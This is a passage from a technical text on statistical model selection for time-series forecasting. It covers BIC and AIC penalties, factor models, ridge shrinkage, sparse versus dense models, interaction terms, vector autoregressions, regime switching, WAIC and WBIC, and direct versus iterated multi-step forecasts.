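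Cross-validation gave more accurate forecasts than BIC, and did as well as settings chosen with hindsight. BIC probably did worse because many of the terms carry a little information about the price. With 728 observations, BIC adds a penalty of 6.6 for each coefficient, so in ordinary regression a term needs a t-statistic of about 2.6 to be kept. BIC therefore tends to leave out many small effects that would together improve the forecast. The comparison did not include AIC, which has a smaller penalty and might have come closer to cross-validation.

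The data cover two markets over five years and include large price changes, such as those during the pandemic, but they represent only one kind of series. BIC might well have forecast better on a series with a few strong drivers among many useless ones. Only two of the other penalties consistently beat the lasso here. One was the elastic net, which adds a penalty on the squared coefficients and so tends to share an effect among correlated drivers. The other was LQ, which penalizes the size of each coefficient raised to a power between 1 and 2. This shrinks the coefficients but usually sets none of them to zero.

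## Keeping all the drivers: factors and shrinkage

Selecting a few drivers works well when those few carry most of the information. In Uniejewski's electricity price data, BIC probably led to less accurate forecasts than cross-validation because many terms each carried a little information. In that situation, a forecaster can keep all the drivers and limit the number of parameters by condensing the drivers into a few factors or shrinking their coefficients towards zero.

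### Condensing the drivers into factors

A factor is an unobserved influence that many drivers share. Employment, retail sales and freight traffic all rise in a boom, for example, so each is a noisy measure of the state of the economy. In a model with r factors, the value of driver i at time t is

Xᵢₜ = λᵢ₁F₁ₜ + … + λᵢᵣFᵣₜ + eᵢₜ

The F terms are the values of the factors at time t. The λ terms, called loadings, measure how strongly driver i responds to each factor, and eᵢₜ is the part of driver i that the factors don't explain.

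Forecasters usually estimate the factors by principal components. They first rescale every driver to have mean 0 and variance 1. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the drivers that reproduces all of them with the smallest sum of squared residuals. The second does the same for the residuals from the first, and so on.

Combining many drivers averages out their individual noise. Suppose each of 60 drivers equals a single factor plus independent noise with the same variance as the factor. Each driver then has a correlation of 0.71 with the factor, while their average has a correlation of 0.99.

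The forecaster then regresses the series on earlier values of the factors, and often on its own past values. Three factors need three coefficients, whether they come from 60 drivers or 600. *Determining the Number of Factors in Approximate Factor Models* (Bai and Ng, 2002) reports that James Stock and Mark Watson forecast inflation this way and outperformed many competing methods.

### Choosing the number of factors

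Bai and Ng treat the number of factors as a model selection problem. One of their criteria is

log V(k) + k × (N + T)/(NT) × log min(N, T)

Here k is the number of factors, N is the number of drivers, T is the number of observations, and min(N, T) is the smaller of N and T. V(k) is the mean squared residual from fitting k factors to all NT values of the drivers.

With 60 drivers and 100 observations, the penalty per factor is 160/6,000 × log 60, or 0.109. Suppose that V(k) falls as follows:

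| Factors, k | V(k) | log V(k) | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.60 | −0.511 | 0.109 | −0.402 |
| 2 | 0.48 | −0.734 | 0.218 | **−0.516** |
| 3 | 0.45 | −0.799 | 0.328 | −0.471 |

The forecaster uses two factors. A third would have had to lower V by about 10%, but it lowers it by only 6%.

On this scale AIC's penalty is 2/T, or 0.020, and BIC's is log T/T, or 0.046. Either criterion would have included the third factor. Both penalties are too small because they are meant for known factors, whereas adding a factor here means estimating its value at every time and a loading for every driver. Even if the drivers were pure noise, the first principal component would reproduce about 5% of their variation, which would lower log V by 0.054, more than either penalty.

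Bai and Ng simulated 100 observations of 60 drivers that shared one true factor, and allowed up to eight factors. Criteria with the AIC and BIC penalties selected eight on average, while the criterion above selected one. With five true factors, it selected 4.94 on average. It works well only with a reasonable number of both drivers and observations. With only 10 drivers and one true factor, it also selected eight.

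### Which factors forecast the series

Bai and Ng's criterion does not use the series being forecast. A factor can therefore explain much of the variation in the drivers and still be useless for the forecast, as Bai and Ng point out. If 50 of the 60 drivers are economic indicators and 10 are weather measurements, the first component will probably follow the economy, even if next week's electricity demand depends mostly on the weather.

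Groen and Kapetanios (2009), in *Model Selection Criteria for Factor-Augmented Regressions*, therefore use the number of factors in the drivers only as an upper limit. They search all combinations of those factors for the ones that help forecast the series. With eight factors there are 256 combinations, far fewer than for 60 separate drivers.

Another approach uses the series to decide how much each driver counts before extracting the factors. *Forecasting High Dimensional Time Series with Dynamic Dimension Reduction* (Peña and Yohai, 2025) describes a method that first multiplies each driver by its slope in a regression of the series on that driver alone, so drivers with more predictive power have more influence on the factors. *High-Dimensional Matrix-Variate Diffusion Index Models for Time Series Forecasting* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) drops drivers that have a low correlation with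 the series, and finds that this improves forecasts in simulations and on real data. But screening can keep drivers that correlate with the series only by chance, as in Freedman's experiment, and a penalty on the number of factors does not account for this.

### Penalties for estimated factors

Groen and Kapetanios prove that ordinary BIC can be inconsistent when it is used to choose among factors, because the regression uses estimated factors instead of the true ones. With N drivers and many more observations, the squared error in an estimated factor is roughly proportional to 1/N. Other components from the same drivers can pick up part of this error, so a useless component can seem to improve the fit. Over T observations, the apparent improvement in T log(SSE/T) is of the order of T/N, which can outgrow BIC's penalty of log T.

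Their remedy is to multiply the penalty for each factor by 1 + T/N:

modified BIC = T log(SSE/T) + (number of factors) × log T × (1 + T/N)

Fosten's *Model Selection with Estimated Factors and Idiosyncratic Components* (2016) uses this form. Groen and Kapetanios's own formula has twice the penalty, but both versions are consistent. With 60 drivers and 100 observations, Fosten's penalty is 12.3 per factor, compared with 4.6 for BIC.

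Groen and Kapetanios tested their version on simulated data in which the factors explained about two-thirds of the variation in the series. The table gives the average number of factors selected with 400 observations.

| Drivers | True factors | BIC | Modified BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 6.50 | 1.01 |
| 30 | 6 | 6.93 | 1.56 |
| 400 | 1 | 1.68 | 1.07 |
| 400 | 6 | 5.71 | 5.01 |

With 30 drivers, BIC selects nearly seven factors whether the true number is one or six. The modified criterion selects the right number when there is one factor, but misses most of them when there are six. Its penalty in this case is 172 per factor, and few factors improve the fit enough to offset that. With 400 drivers, the factors are easier to estimate and the two criteria differ much less.

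Groen and Kapetanios also forecast US inflation and the federal funds rate, the US central bank's main interest rate. They extracted up to eight factors from 106 monthly series, using a 13-year moving window. The table shows the root mean squared error divided by that of an autoregression, so figures below 1 mean the factors helped.

| Forecast | BIC, 1973–2008 | Modified BIC, 1973–2008 | BIC, 1985–2008 | Modified BIC, 1985–2008 |
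|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, 1 month ahead | 1.03 | 0.98 | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| Inflation, 12 months ahead | 1.05 | 0.99 | 1.05 | 1.03 |
| Funds rate, 1 month ahead | 0.92 | 0.88 | 1.36 | 1.19 |
| Funds rate, 12 months ahead | 0.92 | 0.88 | 1.03 | 0.99 |

The modified criterion had the smaller error in every row, by 3% to 6% over the whole period. Its advantage over the autoregression was less consistent. After 1985, the one-month forecast of the funds rate was 19% worse with the factors than with the autoregression, even under the modified criterion.

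### Adding back a driver's own movements

A regression on factors discards everything specific to each driver. This loses useful information if the series is closely linked to one of them, as inflation may be to unemployment. Fosten therefore lets the forecaster add the individual components (the eᵢₜ terms) of a few drivers to the regression.

These components are harder to estimate in a way that matters for selection, and Fosten proves that BIC is then inconsistent however many drivers and observations there are. The modified BIC also fails if the number of drivers grows faster than the square root of T. Of the six criteria he proposes, the one that did best in his simulations adds this penalty to T log(SSE/T) for every factor or individual component:

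2T × log(log m)/m, where m is the smaller of √T and N

With 60 drivers and 100 observations, m is 10 and the penalty is 16.7. A term then needs a t-statistic of about 4 to enter the model, although adding a term starts to improve forecasts at about 1. The criterion is suited to identifying the right terms, but it may exclude some that would improve forecasts.

In Fosten's simulations, AIC and BIC selected too many terms at every sample size, often close to the maximum of five factors and five individual components. The numbers selected by his own criteria approached the correct ones as the samples grew. But better selection cannot help much if the drivers contain little information about the future. When he forecast exchange rates against the dollar using the individual components of each currency and of others, the median error across currencies was usually larger than that of a no-change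 forecast, and none of the improvements was significant at the 5% level.

### Shrinking the coefficients

Ridge regression keeps every driver but reduces its coefficient. It minimises

SSE + λ × (sum of the squared coefficients)

where λ now stands for the strength of the shrinkage, not a loading. Unlike the lasso, ridge does not set coefficients to exactly zero. If Z is the matrix of standardised drivers and y is the series, measured from its mean, the ridge coefficients are

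(Z′Z + λI)⁻¹Z′y

Counting these coefficients would overstate how flexible the model is. AIC's penalty corrects for the difference between the fit to old data and to new. For squared error with fixed driver values, the expected difference is twice the noise variance times a sum over all observations. Each term in the sum is the amount by which a fitted value moves when its own observation rises by one unit. Under least squares the sum is exactly the number of coefficients. Under ridge it is smaller, because shrinkage makes the fitted values less responsive:

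effective number of parameters = trace[Z(Z′Z + λI)⁻¹Z′] = sum of dⱼ/(dⱼ + λ)

Each principal component of the drivers has its own dⱼ, equal to the component's sum of squares over the sample. To compute AIC, the forecaster uses this total in place of the number of coefficients, then adds one for the intercept and one for the error variance. The result is approximate and assumes that the forecaster chose λ in advance.

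Suppose there are 50 uncorrelated drivers and 100 observations, so that every dⱼ is 100. If λ is 100, ridge halves each least-squares coefficient, and the effective number of parameters is 25. If instead every pair of drivers has a correlation of 0.9, the first dⱼ is 4,510 and the other 49 are 10 each. With the same λ, ridge keeps 98% of the first component's coefficient and 9% of each of the others, and the effective number of parameters falls to 5.4.

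When drivers are strongly correlated, ridge regression is much like a regression on their leading factors, but without a sharp cut-off between the factors it uses and those it drops. *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning* (2025) cites a proof that the two methods become equivalent for such drivers in large samples.

Whether shrinkage beats selection depends on how the drivers' effects are distributed. The next table shows the expected squared error in excess of the noise, again assuming 50 uncorrelated drivers, 100 observations and a noise variance of 1. In the first case, every driver has an effect of 0.1. In the second, two drivers have an effect of 0.5 and the other 48 have none. The drivers' total influence on the series is the same in both cases.

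| Method | 50 weak drivers | 2 strong drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Omit all drivers | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Least squares with all drivers | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Select by AIC | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| Select by BIC | 0.62 | 0.12 |
| Ridge with λ = 100 | **0.25** | 0.25 |

Selection by BIC does better than ridge when there are two strong drivers, but when all 50 are weak, selection by either criterion does worse than omitting every driver. It then keeps only a few of them, with exaggerated coefficients. Ridge does equally well in both cases.

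### Do economic series depend on few drivers or many?

Statisticians call a model sparse if most of its coefficients are zero and dense if most are not. Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2021), in *Economic Predictions with Big Data*, asked which kind fits economic data better. Their model gives each driver a probability q of having a nonzero coefficient and draws the nonzero coefficients from a normal distribution whose variance controls the shrinkage. They estimated both q and the variance from the data, so they assumed neither sparsity nor shrinkage.

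Giannone and colleagues applied the model to six datasets, including US economic activity, stock returns and crime rates. They found clear evidence for a low q only in the crime data. In the other five, models with more than a handful of drivers were more probable, provided they also shrank the coefficients more. The data gave little evidence about which drivers belonged in the model, so a forecaster who reports one small set gives a false impression of certainty. Their model also forecast better than sparse ones in all six applications.

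Critics have questioned the role of the prior distribution. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity* (2020) re-examined the same model and found that the apparent degree of sparsity changed with the prior for the coefficients. Giannone and colleagues acknowledge that their method may perform poorly if the nonzero coefficients are far from normally distributed. In an earlier version of their paper (2019), they reported that a clearer pattern of sparsity emerged only with a prior that strongly favoured very small models. So the data do not rule out sparsity, but a finding of sparsity may result largely from the choice of prior.

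There is also a theoretical reason to expect dense models. *Benign Overfitting in Economic Forecasting via Noise Regularization* (2023) shows that if a few hidden factors influence both the series and its many drivers, the best regression gives each driver a small coefficient. In the earlier example of 60 noisy measures of one factor, the best regression for a series equal to that factor has a coefficient of only 1/61 on each measure.

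Sparsity also depends on how the forecaster writes the model. Suppose demand is one unit higher in the first quarter than in the other three. With the fourth quarter as the baseline, the seasonal coefficients are 1, 0 and 0. With the first quarter as the baseline, they are −1, −1 and −1. Least squares gives the same forecasts either way, but a method that favours zeros does not. Kolesár, Müller and Roelsgaard (2023) found in *The Fragility of Sparsity* that such choices could move estimates by two standard errors or more. Their tests also tended to reject sparsity in all three applications, although the paper is about estimating effects, not forecasting.

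In *Sparse structures with LASSO through Principal Components* (2019), most sparse models forecast investment more accurately than models with factors from all the drivers, mainly because the factor models did badly between 2008 and 2014. This does not show that investment depends on few drivers, because when many drivers reflect the same hidden influences, several sets with no driver in common can predict about equally well (*Bad estimation, good prediction*, 2025). A small set may still be worth using simply because it is easier to collect and update.

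### Models with thousands of features

The dispute over very large models concerns stock returns. Bryan Kelly, Semyon Malamud and Kangying Zhou argued in 2024 for a "virtue of complexity": larger models forecast returns better, even when they have far more coefficients than observations. They turned a few economic predictors into thousands of random features, each a nonlinear function of a randomly weighted sum of the predictors. *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2025) follows the same approach with up to 20,000 features and estimates their coefficients by ridge regression.

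Laguerre (2026) reports in *Is sophistication a panacea?* that the average return on Kelly and colleagues' trading strategy rose with the number of features. Stefan Nagel objected in 2025 that the strategy's success came from something much simpler, betting that recent returns would continue, which happened to be profitable in the historical data. Ridge forecasts are weighted sums of the returns in the fitting period, which could be as short as 12 months. In so short a period, the months most like the present are usually the latest ones, so the forecast is close to a weighted average of recent returns.

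Laguerre also cites a 2025 result by Shen and Xiu that, when the signal is weak, ridge beats a forecast of zero only with substantial shrinkage. To see why in the 50-driver example, suppose the drivers' combined effect has a variance of 0.05, so that they could explain at most about 5% of the variation, which is high for stock returns. Omitting them all adds 0.05 to the expected squared error, and least squares adds 0.50. Ridge beats omitting them only if λ is above 450. Even at the best λ, 1,000, ridge adds 0.045, only 0.005 less than omitting them.

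Laguerre derives a similar boundary for random features. Below a certain λ, the large model cannot beat a forecast of zero, however strong the signal. The boundary is harder to exceed if the relationship changes after the fitting period. If the signal also weakens, the resulting loss grows with the number of features. This is a strong reason for caution about the virtue of complexity in markets that change.

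Neither side's results justify penalising each of 20,000 coefficients as a full parameter. With 12 observations, ridge has at most 12 effective parameters, so AIC's penalty for the features is at most 24, not 40,000. Even with this correction, AIC is not safe for models with more features than observations. As λ approaches zero, their SSE usually does too, so log SSE falls without limit while the penalty stays bounded. AIC and BIC would therefore choose a model with λ close to zero, however badly it forecasts. They are usable only when λ is large enough to keep the effective number of parameters well below the number of observations. Otherwise, the forecaster has to compare the models on held-out data.

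## Drivers that interact or influence one another

In the models so far, each driver adds its own effect to the forecast regardless of the other drivers' values, and the series has no effect on the drivers. Electricity demand violates both assumptions. A hot day raises demand more if the air is humid. High demand also raises the electricity price, which in turn affects later demand. Both effects are often called interactions, but they need different models. A regression can use an extra term to represent how humidity changes the response to heat, while feedback between demand and price requires a system of equations.

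### Interaction terms

For temperature T and humidity H, the interaction term is their product:

demand = a + bT + cH + dTH + error

If a model of electricity demand includes the product of temperature and humidity, an extra degree raises demand by b + dH, where b is the coefficient on temperature, d is the coefficient on the product, and H is the humidity in percent. For example, if b is 10 megawatts and d is 0.5, an extra degree adds 30 megawatts at 40% humidity and 50 at 80%. In AIC and BIC, the product counts as one more driver with one more coefficient.

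Maia-Silva, Kumar and Nateghi (2020), in *The critical role of humidity in modeling summer electricity demand*, found that projections based on air temperature alone understated cooling demand by up to 10–15% in states such as California and Texas. Those projections left out humidity entirely, so the result doesn't show how much of the error comes from the interaction between temperature and humidity.

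The number of possible interactions grows quickly with the number of drivers. Ten drivers form 45 pairs, while 20 form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. With 200 observations and 190 useless, uncorrelated pairs, AIC selects about 30 of the pairs and BIC about 4. If the penalty depends on the number of candidates, as in extended BIC, that number should therefore include every pair the forecaster is willing to consider.

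### Pairs that a search can miss

Forecasters who save time by selecting single drivers first, then trying only the products of those selected, can miss a pair of drivers that matters only jointly. Suppose temperature and humidity are independent and normally distributed, and we measure each in standard deviations from its average. Suppose also that demand depends only on their product, with a coefficient of 0.5, plus noise with a variance of 1. Heat then raises demand in humid weather and lowers it in dry weather, and the two effects cancel on average.

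With 200 observations, adding the product of the two drivers would lower −2 log-likelihood by about 45. But the search tries the product only after selecting both drivers, which happens about 5% of the time with AIC and 0.3% with BIC. More data would not raise these rates, because neither driver is correlated with demand.

Hao and Zhang (2014), in *A Note on High Dimensional Linear Regression with Interactions*, discuss a similar counterexample by Berwin Turlach, in which the series depends on the squared distance between a driver and the middle of its range. They consider this case too special to be representative. If the turning point were anywhere else, the driver would be correlated with the series and the search could find it. Likewise, temperature almost certainly has some effect on demand at average humidity.

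Hao and Zhang also prove that if the drivers have a symmetric joint distribution, leaving out their products does not distort the drivers' own linear effects. But the omitted products add to the noise, which makes weak drivers harder to detect. A forecaster who expects a particular interaction can include it as a candidate from the start.

### Keeping the main effects

The terms bT and cH are the main effects of the two drivers. Under the marginality principle, which Hao and Zhang trace to John Nelder, a model may include a product only if it also includes both main effects, because the zero point of a scale is usually arbitrary. In a model with the product alone, humidity has no effect when the temperature is zero. Zero is the freezing point of water in Celsius but about −18 °C in Fahrenheit, so the two scales give different models with different AICs. With both main effects included, the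 choice of scale changes the coefficients but not the forecasts or the AIC.

If the main effects are unnecessary, including them adds two coefficients, which with 200 observations raises the penalty by 4 in AIC and 10.6 in BIC. Leaving them out may be worthwhile when zero has a real meaning. For example, hot weather cannot increase the electricity used by air conditioners if there are none.

Hao and Zhang tested two forward searches that follow the principle, using BIC and extended BIC to decide how many terms to include. They simulated 200 observations and 1,000 drivers, which allow 501,500 possible terms including squares and interactions, and the true model had nine terms. The two-stage search finished selecting main effects before it tested any interactions. The combined search made an interaction eligible as soon as both of its drivers were in the model.

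| | Two-stage search | Combined search |
|---|---|---|
| Found exactly the right main effects | 61% | 96% |
| Found exactly the right interactions | 48% | 90% |
| Variance explained in new data | 79% | 91% |

The combined search explained about as much of the variance in new data as the true model did. Since both searches used the same criteria, the difference comes from the order in which they considered the terms. The experiment used independent observations and did not include AIC, so it provides little evidence about which criterion is best for interactions in a time series.

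A stronger restriction is to assume that interactions occur only between drivers that have main effects of their own. If five of 20 drivers have main effects, this leaves 10 possible pairs. Requiring only one driver of each pair to have a main effect leaves 85, compared with 190 when there is no restriction. *High-dimensional Adaptive Minimax Sparse Estimation with Interactions* (2018) gives the error from finding and estimating r real interactions among K possible ones as proportional to

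r × (1 + log(K/r))/n

With two real interactions, 200 observations and a constant of proportionality of 1, the error is 0.026 times the noise variance for 10 possible pairs, 0.047 for 85 and 0.056 for 190. The stronger assumption therefore roughly halves this part of the error. But the main effects also have to be estimated, and the paper finds that the overall rate improves only in certain situations.

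### Vector autoregressions

When the series and its drivers influence one another, a forecaster can model them all together. A vector autoregression (VAR) predicts each variable from past values of every variable in the system:

yₜ = c + A₁yₜ₋₁ + … + Aₘyₜ₋ₘ + uₜ

Here yₜ is the list of all N variables at time t, c is a list of intercepts, each A is an N-by-N matrix of coefficients, and uₜ is the list of errors. The model also forecasts the drivers, so the forecaster does not need to get their future values from elsewhere.

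A VAR with 7 variables and 4 lags has 203 coefficients, because each of its 7 equations has 28 plus an intercept. Each further lag adds 49. To choose the number of lags, the forecaster can use the same criteria as before, replacing n log(SSE/n) with n log(det Σ), where det Σ is the determinant of the residuals' covariance matrix.

The next table shows the penalty for one more lag when n is 200. The last column shows how much each equation's residual variance must fall to offset the penalty, if the residuals are uncorrelated and all the variances fall by the same proportion.

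| Criterion | Penalty for one more lag | Required fall in each variance |
|---|---|---|
| AIC | 98 | 7% |
| Hannan–Quinn (c = 1) | 163 | 11% |
| BIC | 260 | 17% |

In a vector autoregression with seven variables, each extra lag adds 49 coefficients, so AIC favors adding it only if it lowers −2 log-likelihood by more than 98. In a long series, a useless lag lowers −2 log-likelihood by about 49 on average, and its chance of passing that threshold is less than 1 in 10,000, compared with 16% in a model of one variable. However, the forecaster must accept or reject all 49 coefficients together. If only one of them matters, it needs a t-statistic of about 7 to offset AIC's penalty and more than 14 to offset BIC's. Letting each variable have its own number of lags avoids this, but creates many more models to compare.

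AIC can select far too many lags when the series is short. With 80 quarters, seven variables and seven lags, each equation has 50 coefficients. Adding a useless eighth lag then lowers −2 log-likelihood by about 177 on average. This exceeds the added penalty under AIC (98) and Hannan–Quinn (145), but not under BIC (215).

A forecaster can't use information criteria to decide which variables belong in the system. The likelihood of a three-variable VAR covers three series and that of a seven-variable VAR covers seven, so their scores are not comparable. If electricity demand is the only series of interest, the forecaster can compare either the scores for the demand equation alone or the systems' forecasts of demand on held-out data.

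### Simulations of lag choice

Ivanov and Kilian (2001), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Lag Order Selection for Vector Autoregressions*, tested the criteria on simulated data. They fitted models with two to seven variables to data from published studies, treated each fitted model as the true process, and generated 5,000 artificial datasets from it. They covered 180 cases by varying the model, the true number of lags and the length of the series.

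They measured the accuracy of the estimated impulse responses, which trace how each variable reacts over time to an unexpected shock, such as a rise in interest rates. Some of the quarterly models were error-correction models, VARs whose variables return to a long-run relationship, and for these the response measured how quickly they returned.

| Data and model | Observations | Best criterion | Reduction in mean squared error |
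|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly VAR | 240–600 | AIC | Up to 27% compared with BIC |
| Quarterly VAR | 80–120 | BIC | Up to 55% compared with AIC |
| Quarterly VAR | 160–200 | Hannan–Quinn | Up to 14% compared with BIC |
| Quarterly error correction | 80–200 | BIC | Up to 82% compared with AIC |

With 80 quarters, AIC selected far too many lags. BIC selected too few at every sample size, which helped in short series but hurt in long ones. With 240 months, all three criteria tended to select too few lags, but the models they selected gave more accurate impulse responses than a model with the true number.

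Ivanov and Kilian warn that the results may differ for forecasting. Still, impulse responses and forecasts several steps ahead both depend on applying the estimated coefficients repeatedly. *Impulse response analysis in vector autoregressions with unknown lag order* (2001) finds that too few lags and too many have very unequal effects on both impulse responses and long-run forecasts. Models with too few lags often understate how the system moves over time, and their confidence intervals can be misleadingly narrow. This favors AIC for a small system with several hundred monthly observations, but BIC is safer with only 80 quarters of data.

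### Thresholds and regimes

The effect of a driver can also change abruptly. Suppose demand jumps by δ when the temperature passes a threshold τ. If δ is zero, every value of τ gives the same likelihood, but the derivations of AIC and BIC require the log-likelihood to be roughly quadratic in τ.

In practice, the forecaster tries many thresholds and keeps the one that fits best, so a useless threshold is more likely to lower AIC or BIC by chance than two ordinary useless parameters are. With 200 observations and a search over the middle 70% of temperatures, a useless threshold lowers AIC about a third of the time, compared with 14% for the two parameters. For BIC, the figures are about 2% and 0.5%.

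One way to avoid this problem is to fix the threshold in advance. Cooling degree days, for instance, measure heat above a standard base temperature, so the forecaster only has to estimate the size of the effect, and the usual penalties apply.

A regime-switching model lets the series move between hidden states, such as boom and recession, each with its own parameters. Kasahara and Shimotsu (2018), in *Testing the Number of Regimes in Markov Regime Switching Models*, explain why standard theory fails when a model has one regime too many. The probabilities of moving between two regimes have no effect if the regimes have identical parameters, and the extra regime's parameters have no effect if it never occurs.

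When the errors are normal, a difference between regimes can be especially hard to detect. Halving the smallest detectable effect ordinarily takes four times as much data, but in the hardest cases that Kasahara and Shimotsu analyze, it takes 256 times as much.

They prove that a forecaster can choose between M regimes and M + 1 by simulation instead:

1. Fit both models and record how much the extra regime raises the log-likelihood.
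2. Simulate many series from the fitted model with M regimes.
3. Fit both models to each simulated series and record the same gain.
4. Add the regime only if the real gain is larger than nearly all the simulated ones.

Penalties can still work, but each needs its own proof of consistency. In *Penalized estimate of the number of states in Gaussian linear AR*, Ríos and Rodríguez (2008) prove that one form of penalized likelihood gives a consistent estimate of the number of regimes in a switching autoregression, without assuming a maximum number.

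### Neural networks and WAIC

Neural networks have the same problem. A unit in a small network might add w × tanh(u + vx) to the forecast, where x is a driver and tanh is an S-shaped curve. If w is zero, u and v have no effect. *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2010) calls such models singular. For these models, AIC does not correctly estimate the average error on new data, and BIC does not approximate the marginal likelihood, however many observations there are.

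Maximum likelihood can also fail. For example, if each regime has its own variance, one regime can fit a single observation exactly, and the likelihood grows without limit as that regime's variance approaches zero.

Watanabe's widely applicable information criterion (WAIC) uses the posterior distribution, which describes how plausible each parameter value is after seeing the data. The calculation, on the same scale as AIC, is as follows:

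1. Draw many sets of parameter values from the posterior.
2. For each observation, average its probability density over the draws and take the logarithm. Add these up to measure the fit.
3. For each observation, calculate the variance of its log density across the draws. Add these up to get the effective number of parameters.
4. Subtract the effective number of parameters from the fit and multiply by −2.

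If the log density of each of 200 observations has a variance of 0.04 across the posterior draws, the model has 8 effective parameters and the penalty is 16. *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models* (2013) explains that a parameter counts as 1 if the data determine it and 0 if the prior does. A parameter that must be positive but whose estimate is close to zero counts as about half.

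Watanabe proves that, in large samples, WAIC correctly estimates the average error on new data for many singular models as well as regular ones. It also becomes equivalent to leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each observation from all the others. *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC* (Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, 2015) finds that, in smaller samples, a direct approximation to leave-one-out is more robust than WAIC when priors are weak or a few observations are very influential.

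### WBIC

*A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) introduces WBIC, the corresponding replacement for BIC. WBIC is the average negative log-likelihood over a flattened posterior, in which the likelihood is raised to the power 1/log n. With 200 observations, the power is 0.19, so each observation has about 19% of its usual weight.

An ordinary model shows why this works. Under the usual posterior, the log-likelihood is on average k/2 below its maximum. Flattening the posterior multiplies the parameters' variance by log n, which increases the average shortfall to (k/2) log n, BIC's penalty before multiplying by 2.

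In a singular model, a number λ takes the place of k/2. In Watanabe's example of a neural network with three parameters, λ is 0.75 instead of 1.5, so with 200 observations the penalty on BIC's scale is 7.9 instead of 15.9. The Alignment Forum post *DSLT 2. Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor* explains that different regions of a network's parameter space can have different complexities, so counting parameters is not enough to measure its complexity.

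The value of λ depends on the unknown true process, but a forecaster can calculate WBIC without knowing λ. WBIC averages the negative log likelihood over a posterior in which the likelihood is raised to the power 1/log n. This gives only an approximation, because the power that would make the average exactly equal to the negative log marginal likelihood is only approximately 1/log n. *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (2019) finds that WBIC tends to overestimate the log marginal likelihood.

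### Limits with dependent data

Watanabe's proofs for WAIC and WBIC assume independent observations, and the observations in a time series are rarely independent. A forecaster can still calculate WAIC from the density of each observation given the earlier ones, but the proofs no longer guarantee that WAIC estimates forecast error.

Kadhem (2026) argues in *On WAIC for Dependent Data* that WAIC's penalty is too small for time series because it ignores covariances between the log densities at different times. In simulations of series with two or three hidden states, WAIC selected the right number of states 40% of the time, compared with 83–93% for versions that add the covariances. The paper reports 100 simulated series for each case, but the percentages are all multiples of one-thirtieth, which suggests that there were only 30.

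The theory also has a problem. Kadhem says the covariances vanish when the observations are independent, which would make the corrected penalty equal to WAIC's. But if the only parameter is the mean of independent normal observations with known variance, WAIC's penalty is about one parameter and the fully corrected penalty is half a parameter.

Choosing the wrong number of states also doesn't necessarily harm the forecasts. When the true number was two, the average WAIC was 671.9 for models with two states and 672.4 for models with three, so their estimated predictive accuracy was about the same.

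A more basic difficulty is that WAIC approximates leave-one-out cross-validation, which lets later observations help predict earlier ones. *Leave-group-out cross-validation for latent Gaussian models* (2022) describes this as testing interpolation instead of prediction. For a random walk whose steps have variance 1, filling in a missing value from its two neighbors gives an expected squared error of 0.5, while forecasting the next value gives 1.

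In *Approximate leave-future-out cross-validation for Bayesian time series models*, Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari (2019) recommend predicting each value only from earlier values. Doing this exactly means refitting the model at every step, which is slow for Bayesian models. Their approximation reweights the draws from an earlier fit as each new observation arrives and refits the model only when the weights become too uneven to be reliable.

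## Selecting for the horizon that matters

The log-likelihood of a time series adds up the log density of each observation given the earlier ones. It therefore measures how well a model forecasts one step ahead, and so do AIC and BIC. A power company planning a new plant needs to know demand ten years from now, but the model with the best one-year forecasts may not have the best ten-year forecasts.

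Some factors matter only at longer horizons. Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann (2010), in *Variable Selection, Estimation and Inference for Multi-period Forecasting Problems*, simulated a series that responds to one factor a period later. A second factor moves the first, and a third moves the second, so a change in the third factor takes three periods to reach the series. The second and third factors add little to one-step-ahead forecasts, so a criterion based on those forecasts is unlikely to select them.

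Fitting a model to the horizon of interest can make forecasts more or less accurate. In the more predictable version of this experiment, with 240 observations, a model selected by AIC and fitted to forecast three periods ahead had a mean squared error 10% lower than that of a one-period model projected forward, but at 12 and 24 periods ahead the one-period model was about 3% better.

### Iterated and direct forecasts

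An iterated forecast applies a one-step model repeatedly. The forecaster predicts the next value, treats that prediction as data to predict the value after it, and continues to horizon h. A direct forecast uses a regression of the series on data available h steps earlier, so the forecaster selects and fits a separate model for each horizon.

If the one-step model is correct, an iterated forecast is more accurate than a direct one because it makes better use of the data. Suppose each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus noise of variance 1, and there are 100 observations. Ten steps ahead, the unavoidable error variance is 4.6. Estimating the coefficient adds about 0.15 to that variance for the iterated forecast and about 0.31 for the direct one.

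If the one-step model is wrong, iterating can compound the mistake. Suppose each value is 0.4 times the previous one plus 0.2 times the one before that, plus noise of variance 1, but the forecaster uses only one lag. The best one-step coefficient is 0.5, so the iterated two-step forecast multiplies the latest value by 0.25. The best two-step multiplier is 0.4, which a direct regression would estimate. Using 0.25 instead adds 0.031 to the expected squared error, however long the series is. This is about twice the expected squared error added by estimating the direct coefficient from 100 observations.

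### Overlapping errors

AIC's penalty assumes independent errors, but the errors of direct multi-month forecasts are strongly correlated even if the model is correct. For example, ten-month forecasts made in January and February share nine months of shocks. This correlation can make a slow-moving driver look more useful than it is.

Pesaran and colleagues derive the correct penalty. For a single driver in a large sample, it amounts to replacing the count of one parameter with

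1 + 2 × (sum over s from 1 to h − 1 of the driver's correlation at lag s × the errors' correlation at lag s)

In the ten-step example with a coefficient of 0.9, this comes to 6.8, so the penalty should be 13.5 instead of 2. A driver with no correlation from one month to the next still counts as one parameter. Ordinary AIC therefore favours slow-moving drivers in direct forecasts, and the bias grows with the horizon.

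Pesaran and colleagues propose two modified versions of AIC. The first assumes that the errors' correlation falls linearly from 1 to zero at lag h, an assumption that would be right if the one-step shocks were independent and counted equally. For the driver in the example, it gives a count of 7.3, close to the correct 6.8. The second estimates the correlations from the residuals, using the Newey–West method.

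As another remedy, they try putting the correlation into the likelihood. For two-month forecasts, for example, the odd and even months form two regressions without overlap, and the forecaster estimates them jointly. The ordinary AIC and BIC penalties then apply.
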